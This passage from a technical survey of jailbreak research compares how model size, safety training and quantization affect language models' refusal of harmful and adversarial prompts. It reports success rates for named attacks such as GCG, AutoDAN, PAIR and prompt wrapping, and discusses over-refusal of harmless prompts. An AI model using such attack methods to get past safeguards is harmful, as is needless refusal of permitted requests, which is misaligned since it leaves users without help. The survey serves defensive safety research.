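where a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. When success is rare, ρ is roughly proportional to κᵃ. If a is 0.5, for example, an attacker has to spend four times as much computation to double a small success rate. In most of their tests, a was smaller for larger models, which means that extra computation helped the attacker less.

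On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% as much computation as a Pythia model's original training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as the original training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Still, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as adversarial training continues. At every model size they studied, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. The two amounts are not directly comparable, however, because a developer does the training once, while this attacker has to repeat its computation for each text.

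The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. Part of this trend reflects the compute needed to run larger models rather than better judgement. An attacker has to run the model at every step, so the same number of steps takes about 1,500 times as much compute against the largest Pythia classifier as against the smallest. Larger Pythia models also took more steps to attack, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps.

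### Refusal at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters

Unlike a classifier, which has only two possible answers, a chat model has to write its refusals. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared refusal in chat models of three sizes. They started from models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, had trained on text from the same source. At each size, they took models from three separate training runs and gave four copies of each the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced twelve chat models per size. They sampled 20 replies from every chat model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used an automated judge to identify the refusals.

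| | 150 million | 300 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text seen before safety training, in tokens | 15 billion | 30 billion | 100 billion |
| Average share of replies that did not refuse | 78.4% | 70.3% | 49.1% |
| Range across the twelve models | 74.6–80.5% | 63.5–77.5% | 46.2–51.9% |
| Jailbreaks refused in all 20 replies | 0.0% | 0.7% | 11.6% |
| Jailbreaks refused in none | 15.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% |

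The difference between the smallest and largest models is about 29 percentage points, much more than the variation among models of the same size. The small models differ most from the larger ones in how consistently they refuse. Even at 150 million parameters, the average model refused about 85% of the jailbreaks at least once in 20 attempts, but it refused almost none of them all 20 times. A model has to refuse a prompt about 97% of the time to have an even chance of refusing it 20 times in a row. An attacker who can retry would therefore get past the small models on nearly every prompt.

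But these models also differ in how much text they were trained on. Magnusson and colleagues used about 100 tokens per parameter, so the smallest of the three was trained on only 15% as much text as the largest. With more parameters and more text, the largest took roughly 50 times as much computation to train. Its greater tendency to refuse could come from the extra text, which might help a model recognise a disguised request. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, and among them greater size gave an inconsistent benefit.

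The safety training may also have suited the largest models best. Chang and colleagues followed a published recipe for a model with 1 billion parameters. In the original training, Magnusson and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) twice as high at 150 million parameters as at 1 billion. If small models need larger adjustments in safety training too, tuning the recipe for each size might narrow the gap.

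The judge's errors add more uncertainty. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four of the 1-billion-parameter models, they found that the judge had mislabelled about 26% of the real refusals as non-refusals. It recognised 97% of the real non-refusals. If its error rates are the same at every size, the measured averages imply true non-refusal rates of about 74%, 62% and 32%, an even steeper trend. For the largest models, Chang and colleagues instead multiply the measured rate by the share of the judge's non-refusals that people confirm. That share was 61% for these four models, and applying it to all three sizes would give 48%, 43% and 30%. This method probably understates the rate for small models, since a model that seldom refuses gives the judge fewer refusals to mislabel. Nobody has compared the judge's labels with people's on the smaller models, so the direction of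 the trend is more certain than its steepness.

These averages also cover only jailbreaks. Comparing the two demands requires refusal rates for plain harmful requests and harmless ones at each size. A first set of twelve models with 1 billion parameters refused, on average, about 74% of plain harmful requests, 51% of jailbreaks and 33% of harmless prompts, according to the judge. Many of the harmless prompts came from tests designed to provoke over-refusal. A 150-million-parameter model might refuse most plain harmful requests and fail only on disguised ones, which would suggest that robustness needs extra capacity. It might just as well refuse fewer requests of every kind, in which case it has learned to refuse less often but is no worse at telling harmful from harmless.

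### Differences between models of the same size

Chang and colleagues also changed the safety data while keeping model size fixed. They replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of training with the same number from other public collections. Both sets contained 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts. In models with 1 billion parameters, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreaks fell from 49% to 25%. This change was larger than the one between 300 million and 1 billion parameters in the main experiment.

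The original models therefore had a refusal rate well below what their size allowed. However, the new data may have achieved some of the improvement by making the models refuse more in general. The original set included 10,087 examples of refusing prompts that its makers had presumably labelled harmless, and the replacement had none, but these counts don't show how often the finished models refuse harmless requests. Without those rates, the result shows that 1 billion parameters are enough for a model to refuse more often, but not whether they are enough for it to refuse more selectively.

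Models of the same size also fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues trained 150 models with 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text, with three training runs for each collection. They compared models by the correlation between their non-refusal rates on each jailbreak, where 1 means two models fail on the same prompts to the same degree. Two models from the same original training run had an average correlation of 0.98 after correcting for sampling noise. Two models from separate runs on the same text had a correlation of only 0.81.

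If a jailbreak worked because recognising it took more than 1 billion parameters, it should work on all 150 models. Only 0.4% of the jailbreaks avoided refusal at least 90% of the time on every model. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why a particular jailbreak works on a particular model. It could still limit how many different jailbreaks one model can reliably refuse, because no single model combined the strengths of all 150.

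### What safety training costs in ordinary ability

If a small network has room for a task or for safe behaviour but not for both, safety training should make it worse at the task. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) used a long prompt to steer models towards helpful and harmless answers, and found that this did not make large models perform worse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) instead changed the models' weights by rewarding answers that people preferred. The small models got worse on a wide range of language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it did.

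A shortage of capacity could produce this pattern, but so could the training itself. Training on a narrow set of conversations can overwrite abilities that those conversations don't use, and small models may be more prone to this even if they have enough capacity for both the old abilities and the new behaviour. Mixing ordinary text into the training would help in that case, but it would help much less if the model lacked capacity.

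Even the smallest text classifier that Howe and colleagues trained usually kept or improved its accuracy on unaltered text as it became robust. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, however, lost accuracy on unaltered images. This may be because an image classifier has to give up faint but useful patterns to become robust, while a text classifier only has to learn to ignore a string of nonsense. A text classifier also has only one ability to preserve, so the text results are weak evidence about whether a small chat model can become robust without losing its general knowledge.

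### Guard classifiers

Developers can avoid this conflict by using a separate guard classifier to catch harmful prompts and replies. The classifier needs capacity only for that task, so a small one might be enough. The theorem on weak filters doesn't rule this out.

Some developers release guards in several sizes, which allows a fairly direct test. Google's ShieldGemma comes in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and all three score almost the same on the developers' own test prompts. This suggests that ordinary moderation needs little capacity beyond 2 billion parameters. However, a single overall score can hide a difference on disguised prompts, which are harder to classify.

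Chang and colleagues used a guard model, WildGuard, as their judge, and their checks show how much disguised prompts reduce its accuracy at a fixed size. Its refusal labels matched people's for 91% to 94% of replies to prompts from five mostly undisguised sources, but for only about 84% of replies to prompts from two collections of jailbreaks. Most of its errors on jailbreaks were refusals that it mistook for compliance. When it disagreed with a second guard, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, the second guard was right about 60% of the time. Qwen3Guard also comes in versions with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so running all three on the same labelled replies would show whether a larger guard loses less accuracy on jailbreaks.

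## Jailbreak tests on released models of different sizes

Released chat models cover a much wider range of sizes than the Pythia classifiers or the chat models that Chang and colleagues trained, but they usually differ in more than size. Pal tested twelve released models on 400 requests, first plain and then wrapped. The table lists the ten models whose size is public. A model's odds of complying are the number of requests it complies with for each one it doesn't.

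| Model | Parameters | Complied, plain | Complied, wrapped | Wrapping multiplied the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 |
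| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 7.4 |

Compliance falls steeply with size within both the Qwen and Llama families, but two models break the trend. Phi-3.5-mini complied with fewer than half as many wrapped requests as the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and Mixtral did much worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 13 billion of its weights for each token. If only those weights are counted, it falls about where the trend predicts. But DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture-of-experts model, was among the most robust models tested. Mixtral was the oldest of the twelve, so its age may explain its result as much as its design does.

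### Whether wrapping hurts small models more

In percentage points, wrapping hurts small models far more. It adds 42.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and only 10.8 for Qwen2.5-72B. But the two models start from different levels, so Pal compares them by the shift in log-odds,

$$s = \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

where p₁ is the compliance rate on plain requests and p₂ the rate on wrapped ones. For the 7B model, the odds rise from 0.088/0.912 = 0.096 to 0.512/0.488 = 1.049, which is 10.9 times as high, so s is 2.39. For the 72B model, they rise from 0.018/0.982 = 0.018 to 0.126/0.874 = 0.144, or 7.9 times as high, and s is 2.06. If wrapping had multiplied the larger model's odds by 10.9 as well, it would have complied with 16.6% of the wrapped requests instead of 12.6%.

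Similar shifts in log-odds can produce very different gaps in percentage points. Suppose a model complies with a request when its tendency to comply passes a threshold, and wrapping raises that tendency by the same amount for every request and both models. Many requests are just below the threshold for the 7B model, but most are far below it for the 72B model, so the same increase pushes many requests over the threshold for the first model and few for the second. If the tendencies follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, equal increases produce exactly equal shifts in log-odds.

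All twelve shifts lie between 1.7 and 2.9. If seeing through a disguise required extra capacity, small models should have clearly larger shifts than large ones. The six smaller models average 2.33 and the six larger ones 2.00, a difference of 0.33 (95% interval 0.0 to 0.7). Qwen2.5-0.5B's shift of 2.90 is the clearest sign of such a requirement. With the 72B model's multiplier, it would have complied with 51% of the wrapped requests rather than 71%. However, nearly a third of its replies to those requests were confused, so its compliance rate is the least reliable of the twelve.

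Even the small average difference may come from judge errors. Qwen2.5-72B complied with only about 7 of the 400 plain requests, so a few replies wrongly flagged as harmful would change its odds of complying a lot. Pal did not measure the judge's error rates, but assumed for illustration that it catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. With those rates, the model's true rate of complying with plain requests is 0.9%, half the measured one. Its shift then rises to 2.80, above the 7B model's corrected 2.60, and the average difference between small and large models shrinks to 0.03.

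The answer also depends on the measurement scale. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that a model had handled correctly before the attack. By that measure, and assuming that every request that succeeded plain also succeeded wrapped, wrapping overturned 46% of the 7B model's refusals and 11% of the 72B model's. That fourfold difference matters to anyone deploying the smaller model. The log-odds comparison tests whether a small model resists disguised requests worse than its plain refusals would predict, and it assumes that leanings are equally spread out in every model. On this scale, Pal's results give little sign that robust refusal needs extra capacity, though they cannot rule out a modest amount.

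*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), another paired test, suggests the opposite. It gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, first plain and then transformed by eleven attacks. Under attack, the share of unsafe replies rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models. It fell for three of the five larger ones and rose by only 3.3 points for a fourth, GPT-OSS 120B. Because the attacks raised the share for some models and lowered it for others, their effect would differ across these models on any measurement scale.

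But the comparison covers few models, and size is mixed with age. The larger models include recent ones such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the smaller ones include the much older Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 4, one of the three models that improved under attack, has only 31 billion parameters. Maple and colleagues suggest that some developers may train models to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. Such a model would do well on this test but would also refuse harmless prompts in the same style.

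### Comparisons that find little effect of size

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of small models, found almost no overall link between size and robustness. It tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, including asking the question directly. The rank correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, where −1 would mean that larger models were always safer. Models trained on more text tended to refuse direct requests more often (the correlation between amount of training text and attack success was −0.49), but this advantage disappeared against some of the more elaborate attacks.

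The average hides large effects in opposite directions. The table shows results for three of the attacks on Qwen3 models, including a 14-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues added for comparison. AutoDAN repeatedly alters human-written jailbreak templates, SimpleAdaptive combines a template with an optimised string, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request.

| Qwen3 model | Plain request | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | PAIR | Average of all 12 methods |
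|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 78.6% | 45.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 84.3% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 72.9% | 40.5% |
| 14 billion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 72.9% | 40.6% |

With only 70 questions, a difference of ten points means little, but the differences between models under AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive are much larger than that. The largest model is the most resistant to AutoDAN and the least resistant to SimpleAdaptive, so whether robustness appears to grow with size depends on which attacks a researcher includes.

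*HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of harmful requests published with a comparison of 33 models, also reports no correlation between size and robustness within model families. The comparison covered six families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the differences between families were large. An attack counted as successful if the model clearly attempted the harmful task, even incompetently, so small models did not look more robust just because they lacked skill. The exception was requests for copyrighted text, where the model had to produce the actual text. Attack success on these requests rose in the largest models, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce the text.

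Pal suggests that the results differ partly because most of the models in *HarmBench* have at least 7 billion parameters. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Pal's test, compliance with wrapped requests fell from 51.2% to 12.6% between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, almost exactly the size range that *HarmBench* covers. The two studies also used different models, attacks and settings.

In a smaller comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each. Larger models tended to be jailbroken less often, but the rank correlation between size and attack success (−0.64) was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so this study would miss even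 a fairly strong trend.

The results for individual attacks are more informative. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 4% of plain requests and Llama-3-8B with none. These rates rose to 82% and 18% when the prompts presented the request as hypothetical or fictional, and to 60% and 64% when they used ciphers, odd spellings or other languages. The smaller model thus seems to be specifically vulnerable to fictional framing, which its refusals of plain requests would not have predicted. But Niloy and Rahaman counted partial answers with heavy caveats as successes, and these made up nearly all of the successes. They had also not yet checked the judge against expert labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found far less harm than the judge did.

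### When larger models do worse

Attack success can also rise with size. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model, R1. GCG, the gradient-based attack that Howe and colleagues also used, succeeded 33.4% of the time against the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 55.3% of the time against the 32-billion one. However, the rate fell from 44.7% at 8 billion to 35.9% at 14 billion.

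These models were not very robust even without an attack. The smallest complied with 34.4% of direct harmful requests and the largest with 40.0%. GCG worked no better than direct requests on the smallest model, but it nearly doubled the odds of compliance on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety training has to grow along with a model's abilities, and that these models received too little of it.

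Some attacks may work better on more capable models. To follow a long jailbreak, a model has to understand the role it is asked to play, keep track of the actual request and write a relevant answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3, the AutoDAN attack never succeeded against the 270-million-parameter version but succeeded 87.1% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter version. Plain requests succeeded 12.9% and 22.9% of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues also scored how relevant each reply was to the harmful request. Model families that seemed to resist complex attacks well gave the least relevant replies, which suggests that they had lost track of the request.

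A model that fails in this way is not evidence that robust refusal needs little capacity, because it might fail just as badly on a long harmless prompt. Such a model also distorts the log-odds comparison. StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat complied with 75.7% of plain requests and 65.7% under AutoDAN, a log-odds shift of −0.49. The 12-billion-parameter version went from 18.6% to 85.7%, a shift of +3.27. By that measure the larger model is much more fragile, even though it refuses plain requests far more often.

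Small models' confusion does not explain every rise in unsafe responses with model size. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports unsafe rates for Gemma 3 models of 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. In one example, the smallest model refuses clearly, while the largest gives an ethical warning and then does what the prompt asked. In *JailBound* (2026), mid-sized models were the most vulnerable, with attack success peaking at 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma.

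The trend can also reverse depending on where the attack is inserted. Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked such models harmless questions but inserted a harmful request into their thoughts. In all three families they tested, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the smallest model was the most robust. It returned to the user's question more often, while larger models tended to continue from the inserted text. When Yang and colleagues put nearly the same text in the user's message, the larger models in the DeepSeek family were more robust.

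### What else differs between small and large models

None of these comparisons holds safety training constant, and safety training can affect attack success more than size does. Wang and colleagues tested seven successive versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, and their average attack success ranged from 25.7% to 58.8%. Two versions of MiniCPM-2B differed by 19 points, and the more vulnerable one had an extra stage of training on human preferences.

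Targeted training can also make a small model more robust than a larger one. *HarmBench* reports that the GCG attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained to resist it, compared with 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, and the trained model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary Mistral chat model.

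*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 121 models. Five models from the more recent Qwen3.5 family, with 4 to 122 billion parameters, scored between 98.6 and 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 47.8. Four billion parameters are therefore enough to resist nearly all the attacks in this test. The Qwen models refused more harmless prompts, scoring about 79 for answering them where the Llama model scored 94, but the 4-billion-parameter model was no worse at this than the larger Qwen models. An advantage of size would be hard to see in jailbreak scores so close to 100, and the results in *JailBound* suggest that the Qwen3.5 models differ more under stronger attacks.

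Deniz and colleagues suggest that models below about 4 billion parameters may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles. Their evidence is that Qwen3.5's overall score rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but gains only about 3 more points by 27 billion. That score also includes factual accuracy, secure programming and privacy, so it is weak evidence of a threshold for refusal.

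Pal also ran all models up to 7 billion parameters locally with 4-bit weights, but ran the larger ones on hosted services, which may add filters. In Kaya's test, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, so 4-bit weights do not necessarily exaggerate the effect of size. Pal did not run any model both ways, which would have shown whether the setup affected these results.

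Another difference is that most of Pal's local models picked tokens partly at random, whereas Phi-3.5-mini always took the most likely one. Suppose a model choosing at random starts a harmful answer to a certain prompt 30% of the time, but its most likely opening is a refusal. If it always takes the most likely token, it will refuse every time. This setting could explain some of Phi-3.5-mini's advantage. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by turning off random choice for every model.

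Judge errors alone can create a gap between models. Niloy and Rahaman first measured attack success with a program that searched replies for refusal phrases, which gave 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They then used a language model as the judge, which gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The program recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed at least 49 refusals in which Llama-3.1-8B used a curly one. Those refusals account for about 20 points of the 24-point gap in the first results.

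Such differences can even change which of two models looks safer. Pal found that Llama-3.2-1B complied with 65.6% of wrapped requests and Llama-3.2-3B with 53.8%. Wang and colleagues inserted harmful questions into human-written jailbreak templates and found the opposite order, with attack success of 7.4% for the 1B model and 16.9% for the 3B model. The two studies used different requests, templates, judges and decoding settings. Their results for Llama-3.2-1B differ by 58 points, more than the 48-point gap between that model and Llama-3.1-70B in Pal's test.

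## Quantized models compared with their originals

A quantized copy has the same training as its original, which is rarely true of two released models of different sizes. If the copy refuses less often, the cause must be the rounding or the software running the copy. But researchers who have audited quantized models disagree about whether quantization makes models refuse less often.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In the table, the formats whose names begin with Q belong to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text, called calibration data, to decide how to round the model's weights. The third column gives the largest change in refusal rate, in either direction, as judged by a language model. The last column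 counts the combinations whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while their text quality stayed about the same or improved.

| Format | Builds tested | Largest change in refusal (points) | Lost refusals but kept quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
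| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

The counts in the last column use a second measure of refusal, on which one GPTQ build dropped 68 points. Among the llama.cpp formats, refusal changed more at lower bit widths. But it changed far more in the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds than in the Q2_K builds, which store fewer bits.

In the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B, refusal fell by more than 60 points on the second measure, while a standard text-quality score rose by about 8 points. Quantization rarely improves a model that much, so these builds may have differed from their baseline in some other way, such as the prompt format.

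Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that 4-bit AWQ quantization was mostly harmless to safety. They tested nine chat models with 16-bit weights, 8-bit GPTQ weights and 4-bit AWQ weights, and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Raising the temperature made decisions less stable, especially in vulnerable models, but combining it with quantization did not generally do more damage than expected from their separate effects.

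Other audits also give mixed results. Kaya cites one by Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), who tested 66 quantized variants and found that no method was consistently the safest. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports larger safety losses at lower bit widths, as we would expect if capacity were too small, but it also finds that the losses depend on the choice of calibration data.

Two audits of the same model and quantization method can disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often after AWQ and 21 points less often after GPTQ. Kaya made AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same model and tested them with jailbreaks. The AWQ copy complied about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. The audits used different prompts and different quantized copies, since the output of AWQ and GPTQ depends on the calibration data and settings.

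Format names are also imprecise. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the files and found that a "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B used 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build used 2.8. Such builds keep some parts of the network at higher precision.

### How many labels change for no good reason

Kaya tested whether rounding in particular changes refusal, or whether any disturbance of the same size does. The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and Kaya chose the main tests before collecting the data for them. Each altered copy received the same prompts as its original, so Kaya could count the prompts on which only the copy complied and those on which only the original did.

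As a baseline for such counts, Kaya used an 8-bit copy of each model, which predicts text almost exactly as well as the original. The models always took the most likely token, so running the original twice gave identical replies. But the 8-bit copies worded most replies differently, and the judge's verdict changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. A tiny disturbance can change one early token, which changes the rest of the reply. The verdict changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates moved by about one percentage point at most.

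A changed verdict on a single prompt is not evidence that quantization damaged the model. About twice as many verdicts changed at 4 bits as at 8 bits. But when Kaya had the original Llama-3.2-3B pick its tokens partly at random, two runs of it disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. For this model and this test, switching to the 4-bit copy changed individual verdicts about as often as rerunning the original did.

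### Two shifts in opposite directions

In the first test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. Refusal is weakest in this situation, so any loss of refusal from quantization should be easiest to detect here. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of the requests, and its 4-bit copy did so on 24.2%. Of the 101 requests on which the two differed, only the copy's reply was harmful on 68 and only the original's on 33, which is a statistically significant difference. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

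Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which reply came from the quantized copy. Of the 101 disputed pairs from Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya labelled only the copy's reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9. Extrapolating these labels to all 562 requests gives an increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), compared with 6.2 from the judge's labels. Many replies hit a length limit just as the model began to comply, and the judge tended to label these harmless. The evidence for an increase is therefore fairly secure, though the size of the increase remains uncertain.

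Llama-3.2-3B's 10.3-point drop in compliance came from the second test, in which the model wrote the opening of its own reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts. The original complied with 54 prompts that the 4-bit copy did not, and the 4-bit copy complied with 13 that the original did not. The 8-bit copy stayed within 1.3 points of the original. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B complied 2.3 points less and Qwen3-4B 3.8 points more, but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests.

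Some quantized copies seem to have become more willing to answer and others less, with no clear change in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The 4-bit Llama refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks than its original did. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B refused 19.6% of plainly worded harmless requests, compared with 26.0% for its original, though this difference was not significant after correction and may be due to chance.

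Kaya also tested whether rounding weakens refusals of disguised requests more than refusals of plain ones, as one would expect if disguised requests took more capacity to refuse. The test used a public set of harmful questions and reworded versions of each. Rounding to 4 bits did not clearly change compliance with the reworded questions more than with the plain ones in any of the three models. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the test could have missed a difference of five points.

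### Shuffled, reversed and scaled rounding errors

Kaya's controls add either an altered rounding error or random noise of equal size to the original 16-bit weights. For example, if a weight of −0.12 rounds to −0.10, the error is +0.02. Reversing the error gives −0.14, halving it gives −0.11, and doubling it gives −0.08. Shuffling moves the +0.02 to another weight in the same group of 64. The table shows how much more or less often each control complied than the original model, in percentage points.

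| What Kaya added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding error, doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Rounding error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Rounding error, halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Shuffled error or random noise (average of six models) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

On average, the shuffled and random versions of the error hardly changed refusal. If refusal were sensitive to any disturbance of this size, they should have moved each model in the same direction as the real error. Reversing the error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the error up or down changed the effect roughly in proportion. The direction of each shift thus depends on which weights the error raised and which it lowered.

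Neither reversed result is clearly different from zero by itself, although each is clearly different from the result for the real error. Six random draws is also a small sample, and in Llama-3.2-3B the results ranged from −7.3 to +6.5. The three shuffled versions of that model averaged −4.8 and the three noise versions +2.5, so part of its shift may come from the mix of large and small errors within each group, regardless of where those errors fall. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the shift does not change sign when the error is reversed.

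A draw of random noise can change compliance by six or seven points. This suggests that compliance in each new build of a small model depends partly on chance, through the way thousands of tiny errors happen to add up.

### What a shortage of capacity would predict

If 4-bit weights had too little capacity for refusal, builds with fewer bits should be worse at refusing, and so should builds that predict text less well. Different ways of rounding to the same number of bits should also do similar damage. Kaya's seven builds of Qwen2.5-3B provide a test of these predictions. The third column shows how much lower a build's natural-log probability per token is than the original model's, measured on the original's own replies to harmless prompts. A loss of 0.144 means that a typical token gets about 13% less probability.

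| Build of Qwen2.5-3B | Bits per weight | Likelihood lost | Change in harmful continuations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | not comparable | −1.2 |
| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |

MXFP4 has the fewest bits and the largest loss of likelihood of any build, but it did not shift. It was damaged in another way: in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, it went on to invent the user's next message. The mixed build has more bits than the default build with groups of 64, yet its estimated shift is at least as large. Q4_K_M and the build with groups of 32 have the same number of bits, but Q4_K_M did not shift and the other build did.

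Results for Llama-3.2-3B were similar. Its AWQ copy has as many bits as the default 4-bit copy and lost nearly as much likelihood, but it complied with jailbreaks 1.0 point more often than the original, while the default copy complied 10.3 points less often. The MXFP4 copy again lost the most likelihood and had the largest shift in compliance, 16 points, but towards refusal. The model with half the rounding error is perhaps the hardest case for screening copies by how well they predict text, because it lost only 0.005 in likelihood but already complied 5.8 points less often.

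For each of these two models, at least one build with 5 bits per weight or fewer behaved much like the original on the test where the default copy shifted. Such precision can therefore represent the original's level of refusal on that test. It remains unclear whether 4-bit weights could represent a much more robust model, because the original Llama itself complied with 45% of the jailbreaks, and the law of robustness sets a higher minimum steepness for a network with fewer bits.

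### At two and three bits

Below 4 bits, general ability also begins to fail, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe 4 bits as a widely accepted compromise and 2 bits as the point where performance usually drops sharply. They distinguish between errors that build up while the network still computes in the same way and a breakdown of the computation itself. A model whose computation has broken down may stop refusing for the same reason that it stops doing arithmetic.

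Ordinary scores can hide the early effects of quantization, because a copy can lose some correct answers, gain others and keep the same total. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) compared models with their copies at 8 down to 2 bits and measured how often both answered the same questions correctly. Behaviour diverged under moderate quantization even where accuracy held up, and more sharply at low bit widths. Refusal can also decline before text quality does. In Kadadekar's audit, the Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-7B refused 12.3 points less often, while its quality score rose by 2.4.

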